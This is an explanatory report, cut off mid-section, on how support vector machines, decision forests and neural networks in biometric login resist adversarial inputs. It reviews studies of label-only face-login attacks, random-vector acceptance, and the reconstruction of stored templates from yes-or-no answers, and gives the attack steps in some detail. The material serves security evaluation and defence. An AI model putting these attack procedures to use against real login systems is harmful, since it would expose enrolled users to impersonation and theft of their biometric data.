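# Adversarial robustness of decision trees, support vector machines and neural networks in biometric identification

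## Biometric recognition, the classifiers it uses and the attacker

Biometric recognition is the automated recognition of people by their bodies or behaviour. The most familiar traits are fingerprints, faces, irises and voices, but systems can also use the way someone walks, signs or types. People use biometric recognition to unlock their phones, banks use it to check customers remotely, and police forces use it to look for one person among many. The last stage of most of these systems is a classifier, a program that has learned from examples to sort its inputs into classes. In biometrics, there is either a class for each person or just two classes, one for the right person and one for everybody else.

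Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a classifier keeps deciding correctly when someone alters its input to fool it. Support vector machines, decision trees and forests, neural networks, and nearest-neighbour methods draw their decision boundaries in quite different ways, so we might expect some of these families to be harder to fool than others. Researchers have tested this on faces, signatures, gait and typing, mostly between 2016 and 2023 and mostly on research datasets. Their results are not measurements of the products in use in 2026.

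The weakness is older than deep learning. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) date the first attacks on learned classifiers to 2004, when the targets were linear spam filters, and note that Matsumoto and colleagues had fooled fingerprint systems with plastic-like fakes even earlier. Such attacks drew wide attention only after 2014, once researchers had shown that tiny changes to an image could fool deep networks too.

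### From sensor to decision

When a woman unlocks her laptop with her face, the camera records a sample, in this case an image. Software finds the face, crops it and turns it into a list of numbers, x. In older systems, these numbers are features that an engineer designed, such as the distance between two facial landmarks or, in typing recognition, the time between two key presses. Newer systems pass the sample through a neural network that produces an embedding, which is a list of often several hundred numbers. The network has learned to place embeddings of the same person close together and embeddings of different people far apart.

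The final classifier turns x into a score, and the system accepts if the score reaches a threshold t. It needs a threshold because no two samples of one person are identical, so the designer has to decide how much difference to tolerate. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), the US government's rules for online identity, explain that samples differ because sensors are noisy and people present themselves differently each time.

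The system compares x with a reference created at enrolment, when the user first registered. Some systems train a separate classifier for each user, with her samples as positive examples and other people's as negative ones. Others store one embedding and measure its distance to the new one, so only the threshold has to be set. An attacker who manipulates the image can affect the decision only through the network that produces the embedding, and the outcome may depend more on that network than on the support vector machine or distance rule that follows it.

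### Verification and identification

Verification checks a sample against one claimed identity. The score of sample x against enrolled person k is s(x, k). If the user claims to be person c, the system accepts when s(x, c) ≥ t, where t is the threshold. "Authentication" is the login that a service builds on this check. People often use the two words interchangeably, but the ISO vocabulary for biometrics deprecates this.

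In identification, the system searches the gallery, the set of enrolled people, for the person with the highest score, without using a claimed identity. Closed-set identification assumes that everyone presented to the system is enrolled, so it always returns a name. Open-set identification allows for people who are not enrolled, so it returns the name with the highest score only if that score reaches the threshold t, and otherwise returns "nobody".

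An attacker may want a biometric system to accept them as someone else (impersonation) or to fail to recognise a person (dodging). The two overlap in a closed-set experiment, where the system always returns an enrolled identity and a successful dodge therefore produces someone else's. A high error rate in such an experiment does not mean that an attacker could choose which identity is returned, as an impostor at a login must.

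### Error rates

Suppose a laboratory runs 1,000 genuine attempts and 10,000 impostor attempts against a verification system. With the threshold at 0.80, the system refuses 50 genuine attempts and accepts 10 impostor attempts. The false reject rate, the share of genuine samples refused, is 50/1,000 = 5%. The false accept rate, the share of impostor samples accepted as the claimed person, is 10/10,000 = 0.1%. Some papers call it the false positive rate. If the threshold is lowered to 0.70, the system refuses only 20 genuine attempts but accepts 200 impostor attempts, so both rates are 2%. This shared value is the equal error rate. It is useful for ranking systems, but designers usually set a higher threshold for a login, accepting more false rejects to keep strangers out, because an honest user can try again.

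Published error rates sometimes measure different things. *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025), the test rules of the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that certifies login technology, counts false accepts per transaction, which may include several attempts. NIST sets its limit on the false match rate, which is measured per comparison.

### How each family decides

In all the rules below x is the list of features or the embedding, and a higher score favours acceptance. A linear support vector machine computes

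g(x) = w · x + b

A linear support vector machine multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and accepts the sample if it falls on one side of a flat boundary. Training places this boundary to leave the widest possible gap, called the margin, between genuine and impostor examples.

With a radial kernel, usually written RBF, the boundary can curve:

g(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²) + b

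Here the xᵢ are the support vectors, the training examples that the algorithm has kept. Each one raises the score if it came from the genuine user (yᵢ = +1) and lowers it if it came from someone else (yᵢ = −1). Its effect shrinks with distance from the input, and the constant γ sets how fast.

A decision tree asks a series of questions of the form "is feature 5 below 0.7?" until it reaches a leaf, an endpoint with a fixed value:

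T(x) = Σⱼ vⱼ · 1[x ∈ Rⱼ]

The questions divide the feature space into boxes Rⱼ. The bracket equals 1 for the box that contains x and 0 for the others, so the tree outputs the value vⱼ of that box.

A random forest averages M trees, each grown on a random resampling of the training data:

f(x) = (1/M) Σₘ Tₘ(x)

Boosted trees add up instead of averaging, and training grows them one after another, each new tree correcting the errors that the sum so far still makes:

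f(x) = Σₘ Tₘ(x)

Random forests and boosted trees are nearly the same to an attacker. *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2015) treats both as a sum of leaf values that the classifier compares with a threshold.

A neural network is a chain of functions:

f(x) = fₙ(θₙ, … f₂(θ₂, f₁(θ₁, x)) …)

Each layer of a neural network computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple nonlinear function to them. Training adjusts the weights θ in every layer. A neural network can produce the embedding, act as the final classifier, or do both.

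A nearest-neighbour classifier has almost no training. It keeps all the labelled examples z and finds the closest:

f(x) = the label of the z that minimises ‖z − x‖²

With k neighbours instead of one, it takes the most frequent label among the k closest.

### Why some scores have a gradient

The gradient of a score gives, for each input number, how fast the score rises as that number rises. An attacker who can compute it knows which way to change every feature at once. For the linear support vector machine, the gradient is w at every input. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first published in 2013) derives it for the RBF kernel and for a small neural network. Both scores are smooth, so they can be differentiated with ordinary calculus.

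A smooth classifier can still have a gradient too small to guide an attack. Every term in the RBF gradient contains the factor exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²), which is almost zero far from the support vectors, so an attack that starts there has almost no slope to follow. A network with a sigmoid output has similar flat regions where it is very confident, because the sigmoid curve flattens near 0 and 1. Biggio and colleagues found that gradient descent could stall in these regions, and added a term that draws the attack towards known samples of the target class.

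Decision trees have no useful gradient. Suppose a tree tests whether feature 5 is below 0.7, and the sample's value is 0.62. Raising the value to 0.63 or 0.69 does not change the output, but at 0.70 the output may jump. The slope is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps. Adding a thousand trees together still gives a step function, with more and smaller steps. Nearest-neighbour classifiers behave the same way, since the label changes only when a different example becomes the closest.

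Papers appear to disagree about whether support vector machines are differentiable, but they are differentiating different quantities. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow, 2016) lists them as non-differentiable, whereas Biggio and colleagues treat them as differentiable. Papernot and colleagues include the final step of the decision rule, the sign of w · x + b, which is flat on both sides of its jump. The final yes-or-no decision is flat in this way for every classifier family, including neural networks, and an attacker benefits from the slope of the underlying score instead. Papernot and colleagues' own attack on the linear support vector machine uses this slope, since it moves the sample along the weight vector, which is the gradient of the score.

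An attacker can also evade classifiers that have no gradient. For nearest neighbours, Papernot and colleagues created a gradient by replacing the hard choice of the closest example with a weighted average in which closer examples count for more. For a single decision tree, they looked for a nearby leaf with a different class and changed only the features tested on the path to it. Kantchelian and colleagues wrote the evasion of a whole ensemble of trees as an integer program, an optimisation problem with yes-or-no variables, whose solution is the smallest change that flips the decision. The problem is NP-complete, meaning that no known method solves every instance quickly, but their solver took acceptable time on the ensembles that common software produces.

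If a gradient attack fails against a decision forest, the failure shows a limitation of the attack and does not establish that the forest is robust. A comparison of classifier families is fair only if each is tested with an attack suited to it, and several published rankings are open to criticism on this point.

### Describing the attacker

In *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2017, first published in a journal in 2014), Biggio, Fumera and Roli propose that designers write down their assumptions about the attacker before they test anything. Their framework covers what the attacker wants, knows and can change. These assumptions determine the attack strategy, which is the best manipulation available to the attacker.

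The attacker may aim for an integrity violation (getting in), an availability violation (keeping legitimate users out) or a privacy violation (extracting confidential information, such as the stored trait of an enrolled user). The attacker may target a specific user or whichever user is easiest. Biggio and Roli later distinguished attacks that need a specific wrong answer, as in impersonation, from those that need only some wrong answer, as in dodging.

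An attacker may know the classifier's training data, its features, its type, its trained parameters and the feedback it gives. A white-box attack uses all of this knowledge. A black-box attack only sends queries and sees the answers. A confidence score helps a black-box attacker much more than a yes or no, because it shows whether a change to the input has brought the attack closer to success. Biggio and Roli also describe a gray-box attacker, who typically knows the features and the type of classifier but not its training data or parameters. They doubt that an attacker is ever completely ignorant of the system. For example, anyone attacking a face login knows that it takes pictures of faces, and can train a model on other pictures of faces.

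That last possibility makes secrecy a weak defence. An input transfers if it was made against one model and also fools another. Papernot and colleagues measured transfer between families of models on images of handwritten digits. When they made inputs against a logistic regression (a simple linear model), a support vector machine misclassified 91.43% of them and a decision tree 87.42%. A neural network was much harder to fool with transferred inputs, misclassifying between 0.82% and 38.27% depending on the source model. They also attacked a classifier hosted by Amazon, using only the labels it returned to train a substitute. After 800 queries, Amazon's model misclassified 96.19% of the inputs made against the substitute. The changes to the digits were large, and the hosted model was itself a logistic regression, so this figure is weak evidence about biometric products. NIST allows at most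 50 consecutive failed biometric attempts, or 100 if the system can detect fakes, before the system must switch biometrics off. An attacker therefore can't collect 800 consecutive refusals at such a login to train a substitute, but one who can buy a copy of the same software faces no such limit.

What the attacker can change depends on the point of entry. An attacker in front of the sensor, using a printed photograph, a mask or a gummy finger, is in the weakest position. Standards bodies call this a presentation attack, and the manipulation has to work despite the effects of lighting, the camera and cropping. An attacker who injects a file into the data stream in place of the camera's output controls every pixel of the raw digital input. Certification has begun to cover injection. Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision* reported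 in mid-2026 that the Kantara Initiative, which certifies services against NIST's rules, had added criteria for detecting it.

The third point of entry is the feature list. Many laboratory experiments start there because it is convenient, but it gives the attacker more control than most real attackers would have. Features depend on one another, so a freely edited list may not match any face or gait that a person could present. Kantchelian and colleagues chose this entry point deliberately to measure how little change a model can withstand in the worst case. That is a sound reason, but the resulting bound on the classifier does not predict how often real attacks would succeed.

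Attackers who can reach the training data may poison it by planting examples that make the system learn the wrong boundary. Roli, Biggio and Fumera studied this for biometric recognition. *Adversarial biometric recognition*, by Biggio, Fumera and colleagues, describes an attack that corrupts the stored templates of a face recognition system that keeps updating itself. The rest of this report covers evasion, in which the attacker manipulates only the input to a classifier that is already trained.

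### What the false accept rate leaves out

To measure a false accept rate, such as one in 10,000, a laboratory compares ordinary people's samples with other people's references and counts the matches. The samples come from what the standards call zero-effort impostors, who present their own face or finger and make no attempt to resemble anyone. The FIDO Alliance notes in its rules that the resulting rate gives no information about a dedicated attack, and NIST lists the same gap among its reasons for never accepting a biometric as the only proof of identity.

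FIDO's limits show how much the acceptance rates for zero-effort impostors and presentation attacks can differ. At its strictest level for login devices, a system may accept at most 0.01% of zero-effort impostors but up to 7% of presentation attacks of a given type, a rate 700 times as high. Even the 7% limit covers only fakes made by a fixed set of recipes, not inputs optimized to fool a particular model.

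Biggio, Fumera and Roli explain that ordinary testing, which holds back part of the collected data, assumes that future inputs will follow the same distribution, and that this assumption fails under attack. Their framework therefore treats the samples of each class as a mixture of untouched and manipulated ones. The designer simulates the manipulated samples according to the attack strategy and measures the errors again on the new mixture.

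They tested this on a system that combined a fingerprint score and a face score, with data from 517 people. At a threshold that accepted 90% of genuine users, the false accept rate was 0.001. They then simulated impostors with a perfect copy of one trait by replacing that score with one from the targeted user. The rate rose to 0.10 with a copied face and to about 0.70 with a copied fingerprint, although the other trait was still the impostor's own. They concede that assuming a perfect copy is pessimistic, and the matchers are old. But further testing with impostors who present only their own traits would not have revealed that copying one trait could be enough to be accepted.

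The same procedure can change which classifier looks best. A second test, on spam, compared linear support vector machines and logistic regressions, each with four vocabulary sizes. All eight models performed about equally well on unmodified mail. Once the simulated spammer could add or disguise words, their performance degraded at very different rates, and the logistic regression with 20,000 words clearly degraded most slowly.

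Evasion by computed inputs widens the gap further, because these inputs can lie where no human sample falls. Training fixes a classifier's score where there are examples but, as Biggio and colleagues observed in their work on evasion, constrains it very little elsewhere. The score in those empty regions depends on the decision rule. A linear machine accepts everything on one side of its boundary, out to the edge of the feature space, and a tree's outermost boxes also extend to the edge. A plain nearest-neighbour rule assigns a label to any point, however remote. With an RBF kernel, the score approaches the constant b far from all support vectors, so a suitable threshold can make the machine reject every point that far away. The acceptance region, the share of the whole feature space that a classifier accepts as a given user, can therefore be large even when the false accept rate is tiny,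 and an attacker who submits numbers instead of a face can target any part of it.

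## Face login with a support vector machine, a random forest and a neural network

Garcia, Choi and colleagues (2018), in *Explainable Black-Box Attacks Against Model-based Authentication*, tested how much the choice of final classifier matters at a face login where the attacker can submit only a picture. They attacked a support vector machine, a random forest and a neural network, each before and after hardening. All three classifiers used embeddings from the same network, so any difference in their results should come from the classifier or from chance. The paper is a preprint labelled as work in progress, and its face network dates from 2015.

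### The login and the attacker

The pictures came from the Georgia Tech Face Database, which holds 15 frontal pictures of each of 50 people, with varying expressions and lighting. The embedding came from FaceNet, a network others had trained on a large collection of celebrity photographs. Garcia and colleagues trained only the final classifiers on the 50 people. In the usual test, on held-out pictures, all three classifiers had a false accept rate of zero, meaning that none accepted a wrong person.

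To log in, a user enters a username and shows a face. As the paper describes it, the classifier decides which enrolled person the picture belongs to, and the login succeeds if the username is that person's. This is verification built on closed-set identification, so before hardening the classifier assigns every picture, even random noise, to one of the 50 enrolled people.

The attacker is a registered user who knows 15 of the 50 usernames. They have no picture of any victim and no knowledge of the model, and they see only whether the system accepts or rejects each login attempt. The attack succeeds if it logs them in under any of the usernames they know. Garcia and colleagues concede that an attacker with so little information can't choose a victim.

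### How the attack works

The attacker first logs in to their own account with their own pictures and keeps the accepted ones as examples of "yes". They then distort the pictures more and more until the system refuses them, and keep the refused ones as examples of "no". This stage, which Garcia and colleagues call QuickStart, produces equal numbers of both kinds.

Next, the attacker trains a small neural network, the substitute model, to predict these answers. It often predicted them poorly, with accuracy ranging from 30% to 80%. Random guessing would get 50% on balanced data.

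The attacker then uses LIME, a method that researchers designed to explain individual decisions of opaque models. *Scoring Black-Box Models for Adversarial Robustness* (2022) gives a short account of it. LIME samples points near one input x and approximates the model around x by a linear function:

G(z) ≈ w · z + c

The weights w show which features raise or lower the prediction. For each feature, LIME also returns an interval of values to which the weight applies. The attacker takes the r features with the largest weights, replaces each with a random value from its interval, and submits the result under one of the 15 usernames, chosen at random. They repeat this until the system accepts the login.

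Garcia and colleagues tried two ways of altering the picture. The pixel attack uses the pixels as features. The latent attack uses a variational autoencoder, which is a pair of networks, one that compresses an image and one that rebuilds it. The first network compresses the attacker's face into a short list of numbers, the latent code. The attacker changes the code, and the second network turns it back into a face. In one example, LIME gave the most weight to latent number 49. Changing it from 2 to −70 switched the output from yes to no and visibly changed the skin tone and the mouth.

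The substitute model is trained only on data from the attacker's own account, so it contains no information about any victim. At best, it learns which changes stop the system from recognising the attacker, which is called dodging. Dodging becomes impersonation here only because the system is closed-set and assigns every face to an enrolled user.

### Hardening with extra classes

Garcia and colleagues hardened the classifiers by adding classes to the training data. The first, called "other", consisted of images with random pixels. It had as many images as the person with the most images in the training set.

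The stronger version added another class called "fake". To make its images, they encoded one picture of each person with the autoencoder, noted the range of the latent numbers, drew new codes at random from that range and decoded them into faces. They call this adversarial training, but it is a weak form because they did not tune the generated faces to fool the classifier. Both classes give the classifier a way to reject a picture that belongs to none of the 50 people.

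### Results

The table gives the share of attackers who got in with the LIME version of the attack and, in brackets, the average number of queries the successful attackers needed.

| Attack | Final classifier | No hardening | With "other" class | With "other" and "fake" classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | Support vector machine | 80% (115) | 27% (125) | 7% (152) |
| Pixels | Random forest | 100% (121) | 100% (119) | 93% (124) |
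| Pixels | Neural network | 87% (130) | 73% (161) | 60% (143) |
| Latent code | Support vector machine | 87% (101) | 87% (105) | 20% (124) |
| Latent code | Random forest | 93% (132) | 80% (99) | 93% (112) |
| Latent code | Neural network | 87% (108) | 87% (119) | 93% (144) |

All three classifiers failed badly before hardening. The forest's lack of a gradient did not protect it, because the attack does not need the target's gradient. With both extra classes added, the support vector machine stopped most attackers, while the forest stopped almost none. The neural network stopped some pixel attacks but hardly any latent ones.

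The class of random images gave little protection against the latent attack because an altered latent code still decodes into something like a face, which looks nothing like random pixels. Similarly, *Hard-label Manifolds*, a 2021 study of attacks that use only the model's chosen label, found that searching in fewer dimensions could halve the distance between the altered images and natural data.

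Garcia and colleagues also ran QuickStart without LIME, which shows how much the explanation method contributed. With pixels, adding LIME raised the success rate from 40% to 80% against the unhardened support vector machine and from 60% to 87% against the unhardened network. It made no difference against the forest, which QuickStart alone already beat every time. With latent codes, LIME mostly changed little, except against the fully hardened network, where success rose from 53% to 93%. Against the fully hardened support vector machine, success fell from 33% to 20%. Garcia and colleagues attribute LIME's weaker results on latent codes to the codes' small size, which gives the method less to analyze.

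### How far to trust the ranking

Every percentage in the table is a multiple of one fifteenth, so each result evidently rests on 15 attackers, and a single attacker changes it by about seven percentage points. The paper's baseline, in which Garcia and colleagues submitted images of random pixels, provides a check on how much the results vary by chance. They list it twice, once beside the pixel attack and once beside the latent attack, although the method was the same both times. The baseline succeeded for 73% and 60% of attackers against the unhardened forest, 87% and 93% against the support vector machine, and 93% both times against the network.

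The differences between the unhardened classifiers mean little because they could be due to chance. In the pixel attack, 12 of 15 attackers beat the support vector machine and all 15 beat the random forest. If the two classifiers were equally vulnerable, all three failed attacks would still be against the same one more than one time in five.

The gap after full hardening is much too large for that explanation. With pixels, one of the 15 attackers beat the support vector machine and 14 beat the forest. With latent codes, the numbers were three and 14. The network's position is less certain, because it did better than the forest with pixels, where nine attackers beat it, but no better with latent codes. The experiment therefore supports only one claim about the order, that the support vector machine gained far more from these extra classes than the other two did.

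Garcia and colleagues do not explain why. A picture unlike anything in the training set may split the trees' votes among many people, so that an enrolled person can win with a small share. If so, requiring a minimum share of votes might help the forest considerably, but they did not test this.

The support vector machine's advantage may also not hold elsewhere. The defender made the fake faces with the same autoencoder that the attacker used. Garcia and colleagues acknowledge that this helps the defender and expect the defence to work with a different generator, but they did not test it. They also warn that attackers could easily modify future inputs to get around the training. They report no false reject rates for the hardened classifiers. A classifier that rejected everyone would score 0% in their table, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from rejecting genuine users.

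The high success rates before hardening need a different caution. Suppose that each altered picture lands at random on one of the other 49 people. A guessed username is then right one time in 49, and the chance of getting in within 100 guesses is

1 − (48/49)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

This attacker has learned nothing, yet does about as well as the real attackers did. Real pictures are not spread so evenly, so the calculation is only a rough comparison. But it suggests that much of the real attackers' success came from the closed set and from being allowed to log in as any user.

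Against the support vector machine and the network, the random-pixel baseline needed only 11 to 31 queries on average, far fewer than the LIME attack. Garcia and colleagues found that the support vector machine classified every attacker's noise as the same person, and that the network's predictions also concentrated on a single identity, so attackers only had to find the right username. This would also explain why the success rate was so often 93%, or 14 of 15, since that person can't use the noise to impersonate someone else. If the victim had not been among the known usernames, the baseline would have failed for every attacker. The "other" class stopped the baseline completely for all three classifiers. Later work has studied random inputs more systematically by submitting random feature vectors instead of pictures.

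The paper's text and tables also disagree in places. Garcia and colleagues write that QuickStart's pixel version succeeds 87% of the time against the support vector machine, but their table gives 40%. They write that the defences cut success by up to 67%, which matches the fall from 87% to 20% in the latent attack but overlooks the larger fall from 80% to 7% with pixels. They also write that QuickStart gets around the defences for all models, although its pixel version never beat the fully hardened support vector machine. The pseudocode passes "yes" to LIME, but its own comment and the surrounding text refer to "no", so it is unclear whether the attack moves a picture away from the attacker's identity or towards it. These errors suggest that nobody had checked the draft closely, but they don't change the main pattern. The table is internally consistent, so its figures are the ones to use.

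### The test on Face++

The attacker's autoencoder came from the same software project as the FaceNet model under attack. Garcia and colleagues admit that this may partly break the assumption that the attacker knows nothing about the model, so they repeated the latent attack on Face++, a commercial face recognition service whose workings they could not see. They enrolled the same 50 people and wrapped the service in a program that returned only yes or no.

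The LIME version got 60% of attackers in, after an average of 155 queries. QuickStart alone got one fewer attacker in (53%), after an average of 164. Random pixels never worked, so the service presumably filters out images that are not faces.

This shows that the attack did not depend on FaceNet. It is weaker evidence about commercial face login, because the wrapper accepted a claimed identity whenever that person was the best match among the 50. A login would normally also require the similarity to pass a threshold, and the best match may fall well short of it. The result also describes the service as it was in 2018.

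### What a limit on attempts would do

NIST's basic limit of 50 consecutive failures would not stop the attack, which needed roughly 100 to 160 queries, because the queries do not all go to one account. QuickStart runs on the attacker's own account, where the attacker can interrupt a run of failures at any time by logging in with an unaltered face. The remaining guesses are spread over the known usernames. Even if the maximum of 161 queries had been divided evenly among 15 victims' accounts, each would have received about 11.

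A limit of five failures per account would still allow the attacker a total of 75 guesses. By the measure used above, 75 random guesses succeed 79% of the time. A limit on total failures from one device or network address would protect better. The attack would also lose most of its effectiveness on a phone with a single owner, because there is only one account to target.

A study from August 2026 measures the effect of a tight limit on current face networks. Paik, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks*, allowed a blind attacker 5, 10 or 30 attempts, with only yes or no in reply. Their attacker does the preparation elsewhere. Many logins run on a face recognition service that anyone can buy, so the attacker buys the same service and has it compare pairs of face pictures from public datasets. If the columns of a matrix A are the embeddings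 of these pictures, the similarity scores form the matrix

S = AᵀA

Factoring S gives the embeddings up to an unknown rotation, which leaves all distances unchanged. The attacker can therefore look for a few points that lie close to as many people's embeddings as possible, reconstruct a face picture for each point, and submit those pictures to the login. For Amazon's service, the preparation cost about $100.

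Paik and colleagues measured the share of people who were matched by at least one of the pictures. With Amazon's threshold set so that one impostor comparison in 10,000 succeeds, five attempts matched 0.14% of the people in a standard set of face photographs, and 30 attempts matched 0.82%. Ordinary strangers' faces would have matched 0.05% and 0.29%. The highest figure in these tests was 12.5%, for 30 attempts against an openly available network with a threshold ten times as lax. The researchers used digital images and did not attack any live deployment.

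To compare this with the older experiment, we can again give the attacker 15 usernames, with 30 attempts on each. If the accounts are independent, the chance of entering at least one is 1 − (1 − 0.0082)¹⁵, or about 12%, for the Amazon service at the stricter threshold. The same calculation gives about 87% for the open network at the laxer threshold. Both systems make the final decision by applying a similarity threshold, and its setting matters a great deal. Garcia and colleagues' design had no such setting to adjust.

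### Later attacks that see only yes or no

Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison of the three classifiers. The same team, with one new member, returned to the yes-or-no setting in *Brittle Features of Device Authentication* (Garcia, Chhotaray and colleagues, 2021), a peer-reviewed paper on systems that identify machines by their hardware and network traffic. This time they used explanation methods only to analyse the attacks afterwards, not to guide them. One of the two new attacks changes the attacker's own signature at random, much as QuickStart does, and the other estimates a gradient. The attacks needed between 30 and 80 failed attempts to succeed, and the systems were easy to fool whether the attack was simple or complex. This is consistent with the doubt about how much LIME had helped the attacks on face login.

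Other label-only attacks on face networks aim to make a wrong decision hard for a human to notice. Dong, Su and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Decision-based Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition*, assume that the attacker already has a photograph of the victim. The attack starts from that photograph, which the system accepts, and changes it step by step to look as much as possible like the attacker while the system still accepts it. They tested budgets of 1,000 to 100,000 queries. Methods for general image classifiers have since come to need far fewer queries, and Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, concentrate on small budgets, including fewer than 100 queries. Such attacks do not help an attacker who does not know what the victim looks like.

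A blind attacker can learn much more from yes and no if the system accepts embeddings directly. Rahimi, Osadchy and Dunkelman (2026), in *Reconstructing Protected Biometric Templates from Binary Authentication Results*, recovered the stored embedding of a chosen person from systems that accept anything within a fixed distance of it. The accepted inputs then form a sphere with the stored embedding at its centre. The attacker submits other people's embeddings until one gets in, then moves from that point in a random direction until the system refuses, and narrows down the position of the boundary by repeated halving. With enough boundary points, the centre follows from a system of linear equations. The expected number of attempts is

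1/FMR + P(d + 1)

where FMR is the false match rate, d the length of the embedding and P the number of halving steps. For d = 512, P = 20 and a false match rate of 1%, this comes to 100 + 20 × 513 = 10,360 attempts. The recovered embeddings were almost exact. When Rahimi and colleagues turned them into face pictures, the same network also accepted most of these against a different photograph of the victim, between 77% and 99% depending on the network and threshold.

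In *How Much Feedback Is Needed to Break Template Protection?* (October 2026), Rahimi, Osadchy and Dunkelman later reduced the required number of attempts to about 2,000. They used a generative face model to rule out embeddings that no real face would produce.

A limit on consecutive failures can stop the search for a first accepted embedding, which takes 10,000 attempts on average at a false match rate of one in 10,000. After that the limit is nearly useless, because the attacker can resubmit the accepted input to reset the count. By then the attacker is inside the account and uses the remaining queries to steal the victim's biometric data. The method relies on the simple shape of a distance rule. A similar search could trace the flat boundary of a linear support vector machine, but the box-shaped regions that a random forest accepts have no common centre to solve for.

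An attacker learns far more from each attempt when the system reveals its confidence score. Kim, Paik and colleagues (2026) also attacked Amazon's service in *Breaking High Confidence*, using 100 queries per victim with the score visible. They set the threshold at 99 out of 100, the level Amazon recommends for police use, and succeeded against 92.8% of the people they targeted.

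## Random inputs against four classifiers and four biometrics

Most of the attackers in Garcia and colleagues' study got past the unhardened face login with random pictures, even though the pictures resembled nobody. Zhao, Asghar and Kaafar (2020) studied this weakness more systematically in *On the Resilience of Biometric Authentication Systems against Random Inputs*. They built sixteen verification systems, one for each combination of four classifiers and four biometrics, and measured how often each accepted random lists of numbers. The random forest for faces did worst, accepting 78% of the lists.

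### The attacker and the systems

The attacker sends feature lists straight to the classifier, bypassing the camera or touchscreen and any check that a live person is present. The system returns only a yes or no. This attack might be possible where a phone extracts the features and a remote server makes the decision, which saves bandwidth and avoids sending raw recordings. The attacker needs to know only the victim's username, how many features the system expects and what range of values each can take, not whether the features describe a face or a swipe.

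The gait data came from 30 people who wore a phone at the waist, with 562 features per sample. The recordings include sitting and lying down, so "gait" is a loose label. The touch data consisted of swipes by 35 people on borrowed phones, with 27 features per swipe. Zhao and colleagues represented pictures of 100 people's faces as FaceNet embeddings of 512 numbers, and voice recordings of 118 celebrities as embeddings of 1,024 numbers from a speaker recognition network.

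The researchers trained a separate classifier for each user, using equal numbers of samples from that user and from other people. The four types were a linear support vector machine, a support vector machine with an RBF kernel, a random forest of 100 trees and a deep neural network. They set each threshold at the equal error rate and then submitted a million random vectors.

### The acceptance region as a volume

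Zhao and colleagues scaled every feature to run from 0 to 1. With n features, the feature space is then a cube with sides of length 1, written [0, 1]ⁿ. The acceptance region of a classifier f is the set of points in this cube that f accepts:

A = {x ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ : f(x) = accept}

A uniform random guess is equally likely to land anywhere in the cube, so its chance of landing in A is A's share of the total volume. The volume of the whole cube is 1, which gives

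P(accept) = Vol(A) / Vol([0, 1]ⁿ) = Vol(A)

The acceptance region's shape is usually too complicated to calculate its volume directly, but the share of a million random guesses that the classifier accepts is a good estimate.

The acceptance region can be large even when the false accept rate is zero. Suppose that samples have a single feature, and that its value is below 0.5 for all of a user's samples and above 0.5 for everyone else's. A classifier with its boundary at 0.5 has false accept and false reject rates of zero on these samples. But a random number between 0 and 1 falls below 0.5 half the time, so the classifier accepts half of all random guesses.

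Adding features does not necessarily help against random inputs. If the first feature already separates the user from everyone else, a linear classifier can give the rest zero weight. Its boundary then cuts the cube of possible inputs in half, whether the cube has two dimensions or 500.

The user's own samples, by contrast, occupy almost none of a high-dimensional cube. A box that covers 65% of the range of each of 512 features has a volume of 0.65⁵¹², or about 10⁻⁹⁶. Zhao and colleagues estimated that an average face user's samples span a volume of about 6 × 10⁻⁹⁸. A random guess will practically never land there, so successful guesses fall in parts of the cube where the user has no samples.

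### Results for the sixteen systems

The table gives the false accept rate and the acceptance region of each system, averaged over its users. The last two columns show the results after hardening with random noise, explained later in this section.

| Biometric | Classifier | False accepts before | Acceptance region before | False accepts after | Acceptance region after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
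| Gait | Linear SVM | 16% | 24% | 16% | 4% |
| Gait | RBF SVM | 14% | 18% | 14% | 4% |
| Gait | Random forest | 9% | 3% | 9% | 0% |
| Gait | Neural network | 21.5% | 20% | 17% | 0% |
| Touch | Linear SVM | 32.5% | 49% | 34% | 1% |
| Touch | RBF SVM | 26.5% | 41% | 26.5% | 3% |
| Touch | Random forest | 21% | 23% | 21% | 0% |
| Touch | Neural network | 32.5% | 30% | 37.5% | 0% |
| Face | Linear SVM | 5% | 15% | 6.5% | 11% |
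| Face | RBF SVM | 4% | 1% | 4% | 1% |
| Face | Random forest | 3% | 78% | 3% | 0% |
| Face | Neural network | 9.5% | 10% | 6.5% | 4% |
| Voice | Linear SVM | 3% | 8% | 3% | 6% |
| Voice | RBF SVM | 2% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| Voice | Random forest | 4% | 1% | 4% | 0% |
| Voice | Neural network | 11.5% | 8% | 9% | 2% |

Before hardening, the acceptance region was larger than the false accept rate in nine of the sixteen systems. Among the four face systems, the random forest had the lowest false accept rate but by far the largest acceptance region, so choosing by false accept rate would have selected the system most vulnerable to random inputs.

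The RBF support vector machine accepted few random inputs on face and voice, but 18% on gait and 41% on touch. Its curved boundary can enclose a user's samples but does not have to. Since its score is nearly constant far from the support vectors, it tends to accept either nearly all of the space there or nearly none. The 18% average for gait may therefore combine many users with tiny acceptance regions and a few with enormous ones.

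Zhao and colleagues found that some gait users had acceptance regions close to 100% even though their false accept rates were only about 20%. In the random forest for voice, the average acceptance region was 1%, but one user's was close to 100% and two others' were about 50% and 30%. An attacker who can choose among many accounts only has to find one of these users.

The results for the unhardened classifiers do not support a general ranking. The random forest has the largest average acceptance region across the four biometrics, at 26%, but without the face data its average is 9%, the smallest of any classifier. The linear support vector machine does poorly more consistently, since its acceptance region exceeds its false accept rate on every biometric.

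The touch error rates look high partly because Zhao and colleagues classified each swipe separately. Practical systems often combine several swipes before deciding, which lowers the error rate. The researchers did not measure how combining swipes affects the acceptance region.

### Why classifiers accept empty space

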